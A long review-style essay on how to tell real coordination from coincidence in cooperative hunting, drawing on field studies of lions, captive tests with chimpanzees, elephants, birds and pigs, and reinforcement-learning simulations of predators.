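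The same baseline leads to a different conclusion in the Serengeti, in Tanzania. *Prey depletion and the effect of group size on cooperative hunting* (Creel, Goodheart and colleagues, 2026) cites George Schaller's counts from 1972, in which lone lions made 37 kills in 249 hunts (15%) and groups made 82 in 273 (30%). At the lone-lion rate, two lions hunting independently would be expected to succeed 28% of the time, and three 38%. Schaller's groups therefore did about as well as lions hunting independently, and worse if they usually had three or more active hunters.

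### Lions that hold back

Scheel and Packer (1991), in *Group hunting behaviour of lions*, looked at what individual lions were doing in such groups. They measured each lion's participation in 64 group hunts of four prey species in the Serengeti. They then fitted a statistical model that treats the measurements as a mixture of a few distinct kinds of behavior and estimates how likely each lion is to be showing each kind. There were three:

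- Refraining: the lion does not take part in the hunt.
- Conforming: the lion takes an active part, in a group where all the lions behave alike.
- Pursuing: the lion takes an active part, in a group where the lions behave differently.

Males refrained from hunting more than females did and pursued prey less. Lions were more likely to refrain when the prey was warthog, which seems easier to catch, and less likely when it was zebra or buffalo. Scheel and Packer concluded that refraining was "cheating", or free-riding, where a lion leaves the work to its companions and then eats from their kill.

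The pattern across prey gives some support to Scheel and Packer's free-riding interpretation. A timid or unskilled lion would presumably stay out more often when the prey was dangerous, and these lions stayed out less often. But free-riding also implies that the group loses something when a lion stays out. If one lion can easily catch a warthog, a second might add nothing or even get in the way. As MacNulty and colleagues point out, Scheel and Packer saw too few kills to relate free-riding to hunting success.

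The wolf data from Yellowstone allow a fuller test. As groups grew, effort fell faster among wolves with no pups to feed, among wolves doing the dangerous work of grabbing and restraining elk, and in groups of good hunters. A free-rider has the most to gain from holding back in these conditions, and incompetence would not explain the faster decline in groups of good hunters.

An observer who recorded only the stalk might also confuse free-riding with the centre role at Etosha. A centre that walks 30 meters and lies down to watch before ambushing prey looks much like a refraining lion, which, by Stander's account of the Serengeti study, also stalks only a short way. But refraining lions stay out of the final stages of the hunt, while the Okondeka centres joined 48 attacks that another lioness had started, began 28 themselves and made about half the captures.

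Stander reports that every lioness present took part in every cooperative hunt, and the lion chapter in Srinivasan and Würsig notes no documented cheating at Etosha. These findings partly reflect Stander's definitions. He counted a hunt as cooperative only if every lioness was watching the prey, which excluded any hunt in which one dozed, and he treated lying still and watching as taking part. The capture figures are better evidence that the centres were hunting, at least in the Okondeka pride.

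### Easy prey and hard prey

The difference between the two sites may be due to the prey. Palmer, Borrego and Packer argue that cooperation benefits lions only where a lone lion would usually fail. Stander cites success rates of 11% to 29% for lone lions in parts of East Africa where prey is plentiful. At Etosha, lionesses hunt fast animals that live in small, scattered groups on flat, open ground.

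If a lone lion catches a warthog in 80% of attempts, a companion can add at most 20 percentage points, and it may get some of the meat even if it stays out. If a lone lioness catches a springbok in only 2% of attempts, a companion has far more room to help. Hunting independently would raise the pair's success only to about 4%, but the companion might add much more by waiting where the springbok is likely to run. Lions therefore have a reason to adjust to each other when prey is hard to catch, provided that positioning makes a real difference.

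Comparing the two sites is a weak test of this idea because they differ in much besides prey, including who observed the lions and how they defined a hunt. Palmer, Borrego and Packer acknowledge that the evidence for complex hunting by lions comes only from Etosha. The differences within the Serengeti are more persuasive, because Scheel and Packer used the same methods throughout and found that lions refrained less when the prey was zebra or buffalo. Serengeti lions also sometimes approached prey in different ways. Stander equates his cooperative hunts with the behavior that Scheel and Packer called pursuing.

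But difficult prey does not always call for different roles. In a typical buffalo hunt, according to Palmer, Borrego and Packer, one lion attacks and the others join in. This takes several lions, but they don't need to pay much attention to where their companions are.

### Do large prides depend on teamwork?

Lions that search for prey together cover much of the same ground, so each should find less food than it would if they spread out. In theory, large prides should not last, yet some in the Serengeti have more than 20 members. *Fission-Fusion Group Dynamics and Cooperative Hunting Stabilise Social Carnivore Populations* (Fryxell, Mduma and colleagues, 2025) models two possible explanations. The lions might cooperate well enough in hunting to make up for the loss, or the pride might split into small hunting groups and rejoin later. The researchers used 12 years of data from radio-collared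 females and modelled wildebeest as the prey, according to *The Secret Lives of Serengeti Lions* (Hughes, 2026).

Either explanation could work in principle, but the data showed that prides typically did split up, with small hunting groups the most common and larger ones increasingly rare. An earlier version of the work, *Fission-fusion group dynamics help stabilize a social carnivore population* by Fryxell, Mduma and colleagues, predicted that hunting groups of more than four females would be unsustainable, and the average group was well within that limit. Fryxell and colleagues conclude that splitting up is apparently the main stabilizing process, and that there is little evidence that Serengeti lions cooperate in hunting, except when hunting buffalo.

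This weakens one argument for teamwork, that large prides could not survive without it, but it does not show that lions hunting together ignore each other. Group sizes do not show what one lioness did when another moved, and Stander's clearest evidence of adjustment came from a group of only two.

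## Captive animals that need a partner to get food

Experimenters can give two captive animals a task that neither can finish alone, then vary whether the partner is there, when it arrives and what it can do. Researchers in the field did not have this control. Stander could not choose the nights on which lioness 34 stayed away, and nobody at Taï could hold back a driver to see what the ambusher would do.

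The most widely used version is the loose-rope task, which Hirata and Fuwa, in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) learn to act with other individuals in a cooperative task* (2007), describe for chimpanzees. It works like this:

1. The experimenter puts food on a tray, or on a pair of joined blocks, outside the enclosure and out of reach.
2. A single rope runs through or around the tray. Both ends lead into the enclosure, too far apart for one animal to hold at once.
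3. If two animals pull the two ends together, the tray slides toward them and both can eat.
4. If one animal pulls alone, the rope slips out of the tray, the other end disappears, and the trial is lost.

The task is useful because it penalizes pulling alone. In some older experiments the animals had to drag a heavy box or pull two handles at the same time, and an early pull had no penalty because they could try again. Suppose two animals ignore each other and each pulls at random during one second in five. They both pull in any given second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so over a one-minute trial they will pull together at least once with probability 1 − 0.96⁶⁰, or about 91%. According to Hirata and Fuwa, the successes of capuchin monkeys in a 1997 handle-pulling study looked like coincidences between random pulls.

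With a loose rope, the first pull determines whether the trial succeeds, so the same two animals would succeed only if both started pulling in the same second. In any given second, the chance that both pull is 0.04 and the chance that at least one pulls is 0.36, so they would succeed in 0.04 ÷ 0.36, or 11%, of trials.

But that low figure assumes the animals start at random times. If both have learned to pull any rope they see, and the experimenter releases them together, they will reach the rope together and succeed nearly every time. Plotnik, Lair and colleagues (2011) call this habit a "see the rope, pull the rope" strategy in *Elephants know when they need a helping trunk in a cooperative task*, and they treat success after a simultaneous release as little evidence of coordination.

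### Two chimpanzees who watched the experimenter

Hirata and Fuwa tested two young females, Tsubaki and Mizuki. Each had learned to pull both ends of a rope by herself, but as a pair they failed their first 30 trials because each time one of them pulled one end and lost the food. Hirata and Fuwa then lengthened the rope to 130 centimeters at each end, so that a badly timed pull no longer ruined the trial, and gradually shortened the ends in stages. When the ends were back to their original 10 centimeters, the pair succeeded in 92% of trials.

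Part of this improvement came from attention to the partner. In the first half of the long-rope sessions, Mizuki looked at Tsubaki 51 times when Tsubaki was not holding the rope, and waited after only five of those looks. In the second half she waited after 25 of 49.

However, the chimpanzees could also succeed without checking on each other. An experimenter kept them occupied until a colleague had set up the apparatus, then stepped aside. In 99 of the 100 short-rope trials, both chimpanzees set off within half a second of the experimenter moving. They had the same distance to cover, so they usually arrived together and could pull at the same time. This is spurious dependence, because the experimenter's movement prompted both chimpanzees.

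Hirata and Fuwa removed the cue by keeping the chimpanzees in a waiting room and opening its door when the apparatus was ready. The pair's success rate fell sharply, and they failed at least 71 of 115 trials over the whole test. Mizuki waited at the rope eight times, once for 19 seconds, but Tsubaki did not come. The pair began to succeed regularly only from the 17th session, when Tsubaki started waiting. In the second half of the test, Tsubaki looked at Mizuki 43 times when Mizuki was not holding the rope, and waited after 40 of those looks. This is good evidence of contingent responding, but mainly by Tsubaki, since Mizuki mostly just had to arrive and pull.

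The one-sidedness is clearer in a later test with a human partner. In the first session, Mizuki and the man succeeded in all five trials when he timed his pull to hers, but failed in all five when he waited two seconds, because she pulled without him. Their success therefore depended on him matching her timing. In the next session she whimpered and took his hand, which worked, and she took it again in 21 of the remaining 22 trials, whether or not he was slow. She never did this with Tsubaki.

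Adjusting to a partner can also make things worse. In *Intentional Communication and Comprehension of the Partner's Role in Experimental Cooperative Tasks*, Hirata, Morimura and Fuwa gave the same two chimpanzees a pile of stones weighing about 120 kilograms, with food in a hole underneath. In the first session Tsubaki pulled 14 times and Mizuki 13, but they pulled together only three times, and on two of those they pulled in opposite directions. Across the sessions they pulled at the same moment less often than expected by chance, and they never moved the stones. Each seemed to be keeping out of the other's way. Their behavior was linked, perhaps because each responded to the other, but it was not coordination, because it did not help them move the stones.

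The animals may have been avoiding a fight over food. Bullinger (2011) notes that in pulling tasks of this kind, only chimpanzee pairs that could feed together succeeded. A pair can therefore fail because the animals don't tolerate each other, even if both know they need a partner.

### What each control rules out

Four changes to the basic task test different explanations of success.

| Control | What changes | Explanation it tests | What could still explain a pass |
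|---|---|---|---|
| Partner absent | The animal faces the task alone | It acts the same way whether or not it has a partner | Company makes it more active |
| Partner delayed | The partner arrives later | Both animals act at once and coincide because they start together | It pulls when another animal is near, or when the rope tightens |
| Partner without a rope | The partner arrives but cannot reach its end | It pulls whenever another animal is near | It pulls when the rope tightens |
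| Recruitment | The animal can let a partner in, and needs one only in some trials | It acts only when a partner or a moving rope prompts it | It has learned which arrangement of ropes goes with opening the door |

According to Hirata and colleagues, Mendres and de Waal found in a 2000 partner-absence test that capuchins pulled a handle more often when a partner was present than when they were alone, so they were not just pulling at a steady rate and succeeding by luck. But Plotnik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the capuchins understood what their partners contributed. The monkeys might simply be more active when they have company.

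New Caledonian crows show why the control is needed. In *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition* (2015), Jelbert, Singh and colleagues gave one crow a stone, but only its neighbor could reach the box that released food to both birds when a stone fell in. All 12 crows began passing the stone to their neighbor within 21 trials. Six of them then had a choice between passing the stone for a chance of meat and using it themselves in a second box that held less attractive dog food. Passing could not produce meat when the neighboring cage was empty, yet the crows passed the stone in an average of 4.7 of 20 trials with no partner and 6.0 of 20 with one, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the six birds individually showed the pattern that Jelbert and colleagues expected of a crow that understood its partner's role.

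### Waiting for a late partner

Plotnik and colleagues used a sliding table and a single rope to test six pairs of Asian elephants in Thailand. The elephants walked to the rope down separate lanes from ten meters away. Once a pair could pull together when released at the same time, the researchers released one elephant first and lengthened its wait in five-second steps, up to 25 seconds. The six elephants released first then had 60 trials each, with delays of up to 45 seconds, and waited for their partners in 88% to 97% of them. When the delay was longer than any in training, they succeeded in 70% of trials on the first day and over 95% on later days.

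One young elephant, NU, scored 97% by putting a foot on its end of the rope to keep it from slipping away and leaving the partner to do all the pulling. Plotnik and colleagues take the variety of solutions as a sign that elephants understand the partner's role. NU's method could equally suggest the opposite, because it works whenever the partner arrives and doesn't require NU to attend to the partner. A high score in a delay test therefore does not establish contingent responding unless researchers also look at how the animal got it. Plotnik and colleagues did so, and left NU out when they compared pulling before and after the partner's arrival. The five elephants in that comparison all pulled more once the partner was there.

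Rooks, birds of the crow family, could pull the two ends together when both birds arrived at once, but did not wait for a late partner. They are the clearest case of animals that succeed together without passing the test. *Cooperative problem solving in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)* (2008) suggests that cooperation in chimpanzees may rest on more complex thinking than in rooks, perhaps because chimpanzees live among shifting rivals and allies. *Kea cooperate better with sharing affiliates* casts doubt on this social explanation, since rooks, ravens and keas (New Zealand parrots) also seem to live in groups with changing membership.

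Training may explain more of the difference. The elephants practiced with gradually longer delays, whereas Plotnik and colleagues report that the rooks had no such practice. Training could also explain much of the gap between two studies of keas that used similar methods. One found a success rate of 18.9% and the other an average above 83%, according to the review *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. The less successful keas had learned the task with a human who always held and pulled the rope along with them, so they had no reason to attend to a partner's timing. The others had gradually learned, by using the apparatus themselves, that both ends needed holding. Ravens that at first pulled too early also improved with practice. In *Partner Choice in Raven (Corvus corax) Cooperation*, seven of 11 birds had waited successfully at least once by the end of two experiments.

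An animal's failure to wait for its partner is evidence about what it understands only if acting early has a penalty. *Pigs solve a cooperative task* (McGetrick, Brosche and colleagues, 2025) discusses pigs that can reach food only when two of them lift a log together. In an earlier study, pigs tried to lift the log before a delayed partner arrived. But a failed lift did no harm, because the log stayed where it was, so even a pig that knew it needed help had little reason to wait.

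### Fetching a partner

A recruitment test avoids this problem because the animal has to bring the partner in itself. In 2006, researchers at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda tested eight chimpanzees, each with a partner shut in the next room. A chimpanzee could let the partner in by removing a wooden peg from the door. The chimpanzee needed help in trials where the rope ends were 3 meters apart, but could pull both by itself in trials where they were 55 centimeters apart.

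In the first session, the chimpanzees opened the door in 46% of trials when they needed help and in 21% when they did not. In the second session, the figures were 97% and 30%. Between the sessions, some of the chimpanzees had a chance to learn that opening the door would bring in a partner, and McGetrick and colleagues note that performance improved after this extra learning.

A second experiment gave six of the chimpanzees a choice between two partners, one of whom was better at the task. The chimpanzees had no preference in the first six trials. On a later day they chose the better partner in 30 of the 34 trials in which they recruited anyone. In 74% of their choices, they kept a partner after a success or switched after a failure.

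McGetrick and colleagues ran a stricter version of the first experiment with 29 young pigs. The pigs could open a door under five conditions:

- The pig needed a partner to lift the log, and one was available.
- It needed a partner, but the next compartment was empty.
- It could lift a smaller log by itself.
- The log was already up and there was no food.
- The log was already up and there was food.

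The pigs opened the door in all five conditions. They were slower when they could lift a log by themselves, probably because they spent time lifting and eating rather than because they understood when they needed a partner. The difference disappeared when the researchers timed the pigs from the last moment they were at the box. The pigs were also about as quick to open the door to an empty compartment as to a useful partner. In a second week, pigs with more experience of joint lifting opened the door faster when they needed help, but that week did not include the other controls.

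The same objection applies in part to the chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that could reach both rope ends may have left the door closed because it was busy pulling, and in the first experiment there was always a partner in the next room. But the difference between 97% and 30% is large, and distraction would not explain why the chimpanzees came to prefer the better partner.

An animal may also ignore a partner because it would rather work alone. In *Pet dogs prefer to work alone*, Wallner Werneck Mendes, Cimarelli and colleagues (2026) let 23 pairs of dogs choose between individual tables and a joint one that was harder to operate. The pairs coordinated on the joint table in only 5% of trials, even though it held better food for 11 of the pairs. The researchers suggest that the dogs did not try hard enough to work out the joint table, so the result is weak evidence about whether dogs could coordinate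 if they had to.

### Rules simple enough to pass the test

Waiting for a partner does not require much insight. Wallner Werneck Mendes and colleagues point out that an animal can succeed by learning to act whenever its partner is close. Hirata and colleagues compare this to learning to pull when a light is green and not when it is red, but they argue that a partner must be more than a signal to capuchins, because capuchins share more food with a partner who has helped them. That may be true, but sharing food afterward doesn't show what the monkey was responding to while it pulled.

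Plotnik and colleagues tested the "partner is close" rule by releasing both elephants together but leaving the partner's end of the rope coiled out of reach. An elephant that pulled whenever its partner was close would have pulled as usual, but four of the five elephants in the analysis pulled much less than in ordinary trials. One never pulled, and another pulled only in its first trial. The fifth elephant showed the same tendency but had only five such trials.

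The elephants might still have been waiting for the rope to go tight, since most of them held their end while they waited. Plotnik and colleagues reply that an elephant waiting for tension should have stayed until its handler called it back. In 50% to 100% of the trials without a second rope end, four elephants left on their own, before their partner left or within 15 seconds of its leaving.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because an elephant could produce both results by following two rules, pulling when the rope tightens and leaving when its partner leaves. Plotnik and colleagues acknowledge that the elephants may have retreated only because their partners did. To test whether an elephant pulls in response to the rope or to its partner, an experimenter could tighten the rope with a hidden winch while the partner stood idle. An elephant that pulled anyway would be responding to the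 rope. Responding to the tension would be a borderline case of contingent responding, because the partner's pull causes the tension in ordinary trials, but the elephant would not need to notice the partner.

Neither simple rule can explain recruitment, since the partner is behind a door and nobody has touched the rope. Suppose a chimpanzee opens the door only when the rope ends are far apart. It might have learned that this arrangement yields food only after the door is opened, without any idea of what the partner is trying to do. Its behavior would still depend on needing a partner, but this wouldn't show whether the two share a goal.

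### The same test for artificial agents

With artificial agents, an experimenter can start all these controls from the same saved moment. The procedure is as follows:

1. Finish training and freeze each agent's policy, so that it cannot learn during the test.
2. Save moments from ordinary episodes just before an agent takes an action that needs a partner. Save the whole situation, including the agents' memories and the state of the random-number generator.
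3. Replay each moment with the partner ready to act, and record what the agent does next as well as whether the pair succeeds.
4. Replay it with the partner removed, then delayed, then present but unable to affect the task.
5. Change only the partner's action, and then only the cue that normally goes with it, as the winch would with the rope.
6. Repeat the test in a version of the task that the agent can finish alone.
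7. Test each agent in turn, and repeat everything with agents from several training runs.

The main result is the difference between how often the agent acts when its partner is ready and when its partner is not. If it pulls in 90% of replays with a ready partner and 15% without one, the difference is 75 percentage points. Each agent needs a separate test because one of them may be doing all the adjusting, like the man who timed his pulls to Mizuki's. The task must also penalize acting early, or an agent will have no reason to wait.

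The solo version in step 6 guards against a problem that is particularly likely with learned policies. An agent that has never been without a partner may freeze when the partner disappears because the situation is unfamiliar, and freezing looks like waiting. If the agent acts normally when it is alone and doesn't need help, unfamiliarity is a much less likely explanation for its pause when it does need a partner.

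## Simulated predators that learned to chase and block

Tsutsui et al. (2024) trained simulated predators and concluded that some had learned to chase the prey while others blocked its escape, much as Boesch described chimpanzees doing at Taï. They relied mainly on how often the predators succeeded and where each one spent its time. They could also have replayed hunts with a delayed or missing partner, but did not.

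### Fifteen versions of one chase

The hunts take place in a flat square with no obstacles, 20 times as wide as the discs that represent the animals. One prey and up to three predators start at random points in the middle of the square. Each hunt lasts at most 30 seconds of simulated time. Every tenth of a second, each agent either accelerates in one of 12 directions or does nothing.

The predators' acceleration is 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's. With "individual" reward, only the predator that makes the catch gets a point, and with "shared" reward every predator gets one. The reward type makes no difference for a lone predator, so there are only three lone-predator conditions, one for each acceleration level. Groups of two and three make up the other 12.

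Each predator observes its own position in the square and the positions and velocities of all the predators relative to the prey. It therefore always has the information it needs to respond to a partner, but it may not learn to use that information.

The predators learn with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward will follow from each of the 13 possible actions. After an action, the program calculates a better-informed estimate:

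target = reward received + 0.9 × highest estimate for the next situation

It then adjusts the network to bring the original estimate closer to this target. Over a million practice hunts, the point for a catch gradually raises the estimates for the actions that lead up to it. The prey learns in the same way. The agents try random actions during training, but in the final tests they always take the action with the highest estimate.

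Because the factor of 0.9 applies at every step, a catch one second away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a catch three seconds away for about 4%. A reviewer of Tsutsui et al. called this "a wildly low discount factor". With such a low factor, a predator waiting far from the prey is unlikely to be following a long plan.

### Slow predators and the independence baseline

In Tsutsui et al.'s simulations, predators at least as fast as the prey caught it in almost every hunt, even alone, so a partner could improve their success only slightly. Tsutsui et al. left these conditions out of the rest of their analysis. They found a large benefit from hunting together only when the predators were slower than the prey, although Atif and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of speed.

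A slow predator rarely succeeded alone. Two slow predators did much better than the independence baseline with shared reward, but not with individual reward. Three did much better than the baseline with either kind of reward.

However, the baseline formula assumes that a group faces the same prey as a lone predator. In these simulations, the prey learned separately in each condition, so the prey that faced a pair had practiced against a pair. It may have been better or worse at escaping any one pursuer than the prey that had practiced against a lone predator.

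The success rates also include hunts in which the prey left the square, although the predators earned nothing for this in training. Tsutsui et al. reasonably point out that a trained prey may leave because predators are pressing it, particularly when there are several. But two predators that ignored each other could also force a prey out of the square.

In another experiment, ten men steered the prey with a joystick, each playing 50 hunts in each of the five slow conditions. Larger groups again did better, and this time the same people faced one, two and three predators. But the lone predator sometimes stopped moving, perhaps because human players put it in situations it had not encountered in training. Such failures lower the lone predator's success rate, which is the baseline for comparison with the groups.

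### A chaser and a blocker

To look for roles, Tsutsui et al. divided the square into 1,600 cells and counted how often each agent was in each cell over 1,000 hunts. They correlated each slow predator's map of counts with the prey's. A correlation near 1 means the predator spent its time in the same places as the prey, and one near 0 means the two maps were unrelated.

| Predators | Reward | Correlation of each predator's map with the prey's |
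|---|---|---|
| One | – | 0.95 |
| Two | Individual | 0.83 and 0.78 |
| Two | Shared | 0.65 and 0.01 |
| Three | Individual | 0.41, 0.56 and 0.45 |
| Three | Shared | 0.17, 0.54 and 0.03 |

With two predators and individual reward, both predators' position maps resemble the prey's. With shared reward, one still does, but the other predator spent much of its time in a few places unrelated to where the prey usually was. Tsutsui et al. interpret the first as a chaser, which covers the same ground as the prey because it follows it, and the second as a blocker, which waits on an escape route. With three predators, the labels fit less neatly. One predator's map has a correlation of 0.17 with the prey's, which is low for a chaser, but the map with the clearest concentrations belongs to another predator, whose correlation is 0.03.

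Two other measurements support this interpretation. Predators rewarded individually usually traveled about equally far during a hunt, while with shared reward one tended to travel farther than the other. Tsutsui et al. also compared each predator's actions with what the predator trained alone would have done in the same situation. Predators whose maps resembled the prey's tended to act more like the lone hunter than other predators did.

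The comparison with the lone hunter is more informative than the maps because it is evidence that the predators were not merely hunting in the same place. But a partner can shape an agent's policy during training without affecting its decisions during a hunt. Suppose prey being chased usually pass through the upper middle of the square. A second predator could learn to wait there and would often be in the right place, even if it ignored the chaser's position.

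Shared reward makes a predator more likely to form a habit of staying in a safe place, since it still earns a point when its partner makes a catch. Staying put may even help the partner. *Social dilemma in foraging behavior and evolution of cooperation by learning* describes an earlier finding that "lazy" chasers, which wander at random but roughly keep their positions, can make a group more efficient because the others close in from another side.

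The blockers did more than sit still, at least in groups of three. With shared reward, the chaser tended to make more of the catches in pairs, but the blocker tended to make more in groups of three. An agent that sat still could catch more than the chaser only if the prey kept running into it.

### Three predators without shared reward

Three predators did about as well with individual reward as with shared reward, even though their maps and distances showed little sign of different roles. The predators could therefore beat the baseline without a visible division of labor.

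Tsutsui et al. suggest that the small space may be responsible. They show an example in which predators with individual reward used the edge of the square and another predator's chase to cut off the prey. If this happened often, the predators may have been coordinating in ways that the maps don't show. A map combines all the hunts without recording when anything happened, so two predators that took turns blocking would have similar maps. But three predators, each chasing for itself, may also have simply left the prey no room to escape.

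One reviewer questioned how predators could be cooperating without shared reward. Tsutsui et al. replied that groupers and moray eels hunt together but don't share their prey. The reply is right that the reward doesn't settle whether predators are cooperating, since a hunter that doesn't share its catch may still do better by adjusting to the others.

### How many teams did they train?

Tsutsui et al. seem to have done only one training run for each condition. They report results for ten random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices), with 100 hunts for each. In many studies ten seeds means ten training runs, but they describe their seeds as different initial positions, which they used to test "the trained model".

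Two details of the results fit this. Success varied so little between seeds that the error bars are barely visible, and separately trained teams would probably have differed more. The position maps also combine all ten seeds, yet the two predators' maps still differ. With ten separately trained pairs, predator 1 might have become the blocker in some and predator 2 in others, which would have blurred that difference.

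The thousand hunts therefore show in detail what one trained pair does, but not how often other pairs would divide the work.

In a follow-up study, *Exploration of Learning Process in Cooperative Hunting with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) found that when two predators hunted together, one suddenly changed roles during training. Groups of three had no such clear specialization and exchanged roles more flexibly. So which predator counts as the blocker in a pair may depend on when training stops.

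Success could also rise and fall during training whether or not the predators had divided the roles. This is only weak evidence against the idea that role division made the hunts succeed, because a prey that was also learning could have become harder to catch while the predators' teamwork stayed the same.

### Testing whether the blocker responds

These predators are unusually easy to test because the same observation always produces the same action. They choose each action from the current observation alone, and in testing they always take the action with the highest estimate.

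The replay procedure for the captive-animal tasks would work well here. In each saved moment, the experimenter would change only the chaser's position and velocity. The new values should come from other hunts in which the prey and blocker were in nearly the same places, to keep the situation realistic. If the blocker then chose a different action, the prey could not be the reason, because it would have had no time to react.

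The blocker would be responding to the chaser if its action often changed, but only to the prey and its own position if its action almost never changed.

That response might not help the hunt, so a second test should measure whether it does. The experimenter could replace the blocker with a stationary disc placed where the blocker most often waits, keeping the same chaser and prey. If hunts succeeded just as often with the disc, the blocker's adjustments would not be contributing anything.

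It would also help to test two individually trained predators together in the square. Their networks have no input for a partner, so they could not respond to each other directly. Their success against the same prey would be a better baseline than the formula because it would include any benefit that two independent hunters get from confusing or surrounding the prey.

### What the reviewers disputed

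The reviewers were more concerned with the networks' internal activity. Tsutsui et al. had used t-SNE, which turns this activity into a two-dimensional picture where similar states appear close together. For predators with shared reward, the states separated clearly by each predator's distance from the prey. In the original manuscript, Tsutsui et al. wrote that these representations "mediated" collaborative hunting.

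A reviewer objected that this causal claim was based only on correlations. To support it, researchers would have to alter the relevant activity and test whether the behavior changed. Tsutsui et al. did not run that experiment, but they weakened the wording to "related to".

A further analysis gives another reason not to put much weight on the pictures. Tsutsui et al. trained two kinds of network to imitate predators that followed hand-written rules. The simpler kind chose the right action less than half the time and the other about two-thirds of the time, yet their pictures were quite similar. A network's picture can therefore look meaningful even when the network reproduces the behavior poorly.

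The reviewers also questioned the claim that the predators did not need to model one another. Nobody had programmed such a model, but training could have produced one in the network's weights. With shared reward, a predator's estimate of future reward depends on how good its partner is at catching prey. One reviewer suggested checking whether a simple statistical model could extract information about the partner from the network. A positive result would show that the network contained this information, but not that the predator used it.

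Tsutsui et al. accepted that they could not easily rule out an implicit model, and now claim only that collaborative hunting can arise without explicit mechanisms comparable to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to others. Nagoya University went further in its press release, *Cooperative hunting requires less brainpower than previously thought* (2024), stating that successful cooperative hunting does not require complex cognitive processes. The simulation can't support a claim that general. Reviewers of Tsutsui et al. pointed out in their public reviews that the predators could see everything in a small, simple arena, where one strategy might work against almost any prey.

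An implicit model of the partner would support the claim that the predators coordinate. A predator that predicted its partner's movements and acted on the prediction would be adjusting to its partner, which it could not do without information about that partner.

### Simple rules can still be coordinated

The hand-written predators show that an agent can respond to a partner by following simple rules. Each predator first checks whether it or its partner is closer to the prey. If its partner is closer, it also checks whether predator 2 is within a fixed distance of the prey. Depending on the results, predator 1 chases, takes a shortcut or heads straight for the prey, and predator 2 chases or goes to one of two waiting places.

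This pair succeeded in 74.4% of hunts against the prey that had trained against the shared-reward pair. Two predators hunting independently would each need to succeed about 49% of the time to match that, but slow predators rarely succeeded alone. The predators' maps correlated with the prey's at 0.60 and 0.20, fairly close to the learned pair's 0.65 and 0.01.

But this does not show that the learned predators follow the same rules. Tsutsui et al. based the waiting places on where the learned predators had gone, so some of the resemblance between the maps was built in.

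An older simulation used even simpler rules. Muro, Escobedo and colleagues (2011), in *Wolf-pack (Canis lupus) hunting strategies emerge from simple rules in computational simulations*, gave each simulated wolf just two:

- Move toward the prey until you reach a minimum safe distance.
- Once you are close enough, move away from other wolves that are also near that distance.

These rules were enough for the wolves to track the prey, pursue it and surround it until it stopped moving. The wolves were interchangeable, with no leader and no signals. Discover's *Wolves May Not Need to be Smart to Hunt in Packs* adds that when the prey tried to escape, one wolf sometimes circled around and set up an ambush, although neither rule specifies this behavior.

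The second rule makes each wolf's movement depend on where the others are. If one wolf shifts to the left, its neighbor may have to shift too, even if the prey stays still. That is contingent responding, and if spreading out helps the wolves trap the prey, it is also coordination in the broad sense. Muro and colleagues show that this behavior does not require communication or hierarchy.

The reverse is also possible. A Taï ambusher that predicted only the monkeys' movements would be cleverer than a simulated wolf but less coordinated.

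An experimenter could also use the hand-written predators to test how much the position maps reveal. The experimenter would remove every check on the partner's position, so that predator 1 always chased and predator 2 always waited. If the maps stayed much the same, the experimenter could not use them to tell a blocker that responds to its partner from one that just waits.

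## Trained predators tested by replacing a teammate

Researchers can check a measure of teamwork by trying it on predators that certainly ignore each other and on predators that certainly don't. Barton, Waytowich and colleagues did this at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning* (2018), to find out whether a team that earns a high reward must be coordinating. Researchers still sometimes assume that it must. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), for example, takes much higher predator scores in a similar game as a sign that the predators had learned to cooperate.

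### Chasers, Springs and a trained team

In Barton and colleagues' game, three identical predators chase one prey around a bounded area. The prey can accelerate 33% harder than a predator and has a 25% higher top speed, so a lone predator would rarely catch it. Whenever any predator touches the prey, all three get the same reward. There were three kinds of team:

- Chasers always accelerate straight toward the prey. Their rule takes no account of other predators, so they cannot coordinate.
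- Spring predators also head for the prey, but simulated springs tie each one's position and velocity to the others'.
- Trained predators learned with MADDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm. During training, the network that evaluates each predator's actions also receives the states and actions of the others. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced the algorithm and reported that it could learn "complex multi-agent coordination".

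The Chasers are known not to influence one another, and the Springs are known to do so. If a measure detects influence among the Springs but not among the Chasers, its result for the trained team is easier to trust.

### How cross mapping works

To measure influence, Barton and colleagues borrowed convergent cross mapping from ecology. Sugihara, May and colleagues developed the method in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (2012) for records such as fish catches. It relies on the idea that a cause leaves traces in the history of whatever it affects. *Parallelizing Convergent Cross Mapping Using Apache Spark* (2019) gives the example of lynx that eat hares. A steep drop in lynx numbers suggests that hares were scarce, so researchers can estimate the number of hares from the lynx record alone.

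To test whether predator A influences predator B, a researcher would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Record both predators' positions at every time step.
2. Describe each moment of B's path by a short history, such as where B is now, where it was a few steps ago and where it was a few steps before that.
3. Pick one moment and find the other moments when B's recent history was most similar.
4. Look up where A was at those other moments, and average those positions to estimate where A is at the chosen moment.
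5. Do this for many moments and correlate the estimates with A's real positions.
6. Repeat with longer and longer stretches of the record, and see whether the correlation rises.

The last step, the "convergent" part, is to check whether the estimates improve with more data. If A influences B, they should keep improving until noise limits them, because a longer record contains closer matches to any given moment. In a model where one species affected a second but the second did not affect the first, Sugihara and colleagues found that the first species' record could still give partly accurate estimates of the second. But those estimates did not improve with more data, except when the effect was extremely strong.

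To check whether A affects B, the test uses B's path to estimate A's, which can seem backward. Fish numbers contain information about past weather because weather affects fish, but weather records contain no information about fish. Older tests such as Granger causality measure whether predictions of B get worse without A's record, and transfer entropy works on a similar principle. Sugihara and colleagues argue that this approach can fail when B's own history already contains the information about A.

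### Why the prey can create a false link

Two Chasers following the same prey will take similar paths, so the path of one shows roughly where the other has been, even though neither responds to the other.

Cross mapping can sometimes distinguish a shared cause from a direct interaction. Sugihara and colleagues applied it to sardine and anchovy catches in California, where one tended to be high when the other was low, as might happen if the species competed. They found no trace of either species in the other's record, but found traces of sea temperature in both. They concluded that the fish do not interact and that temperature affects both.

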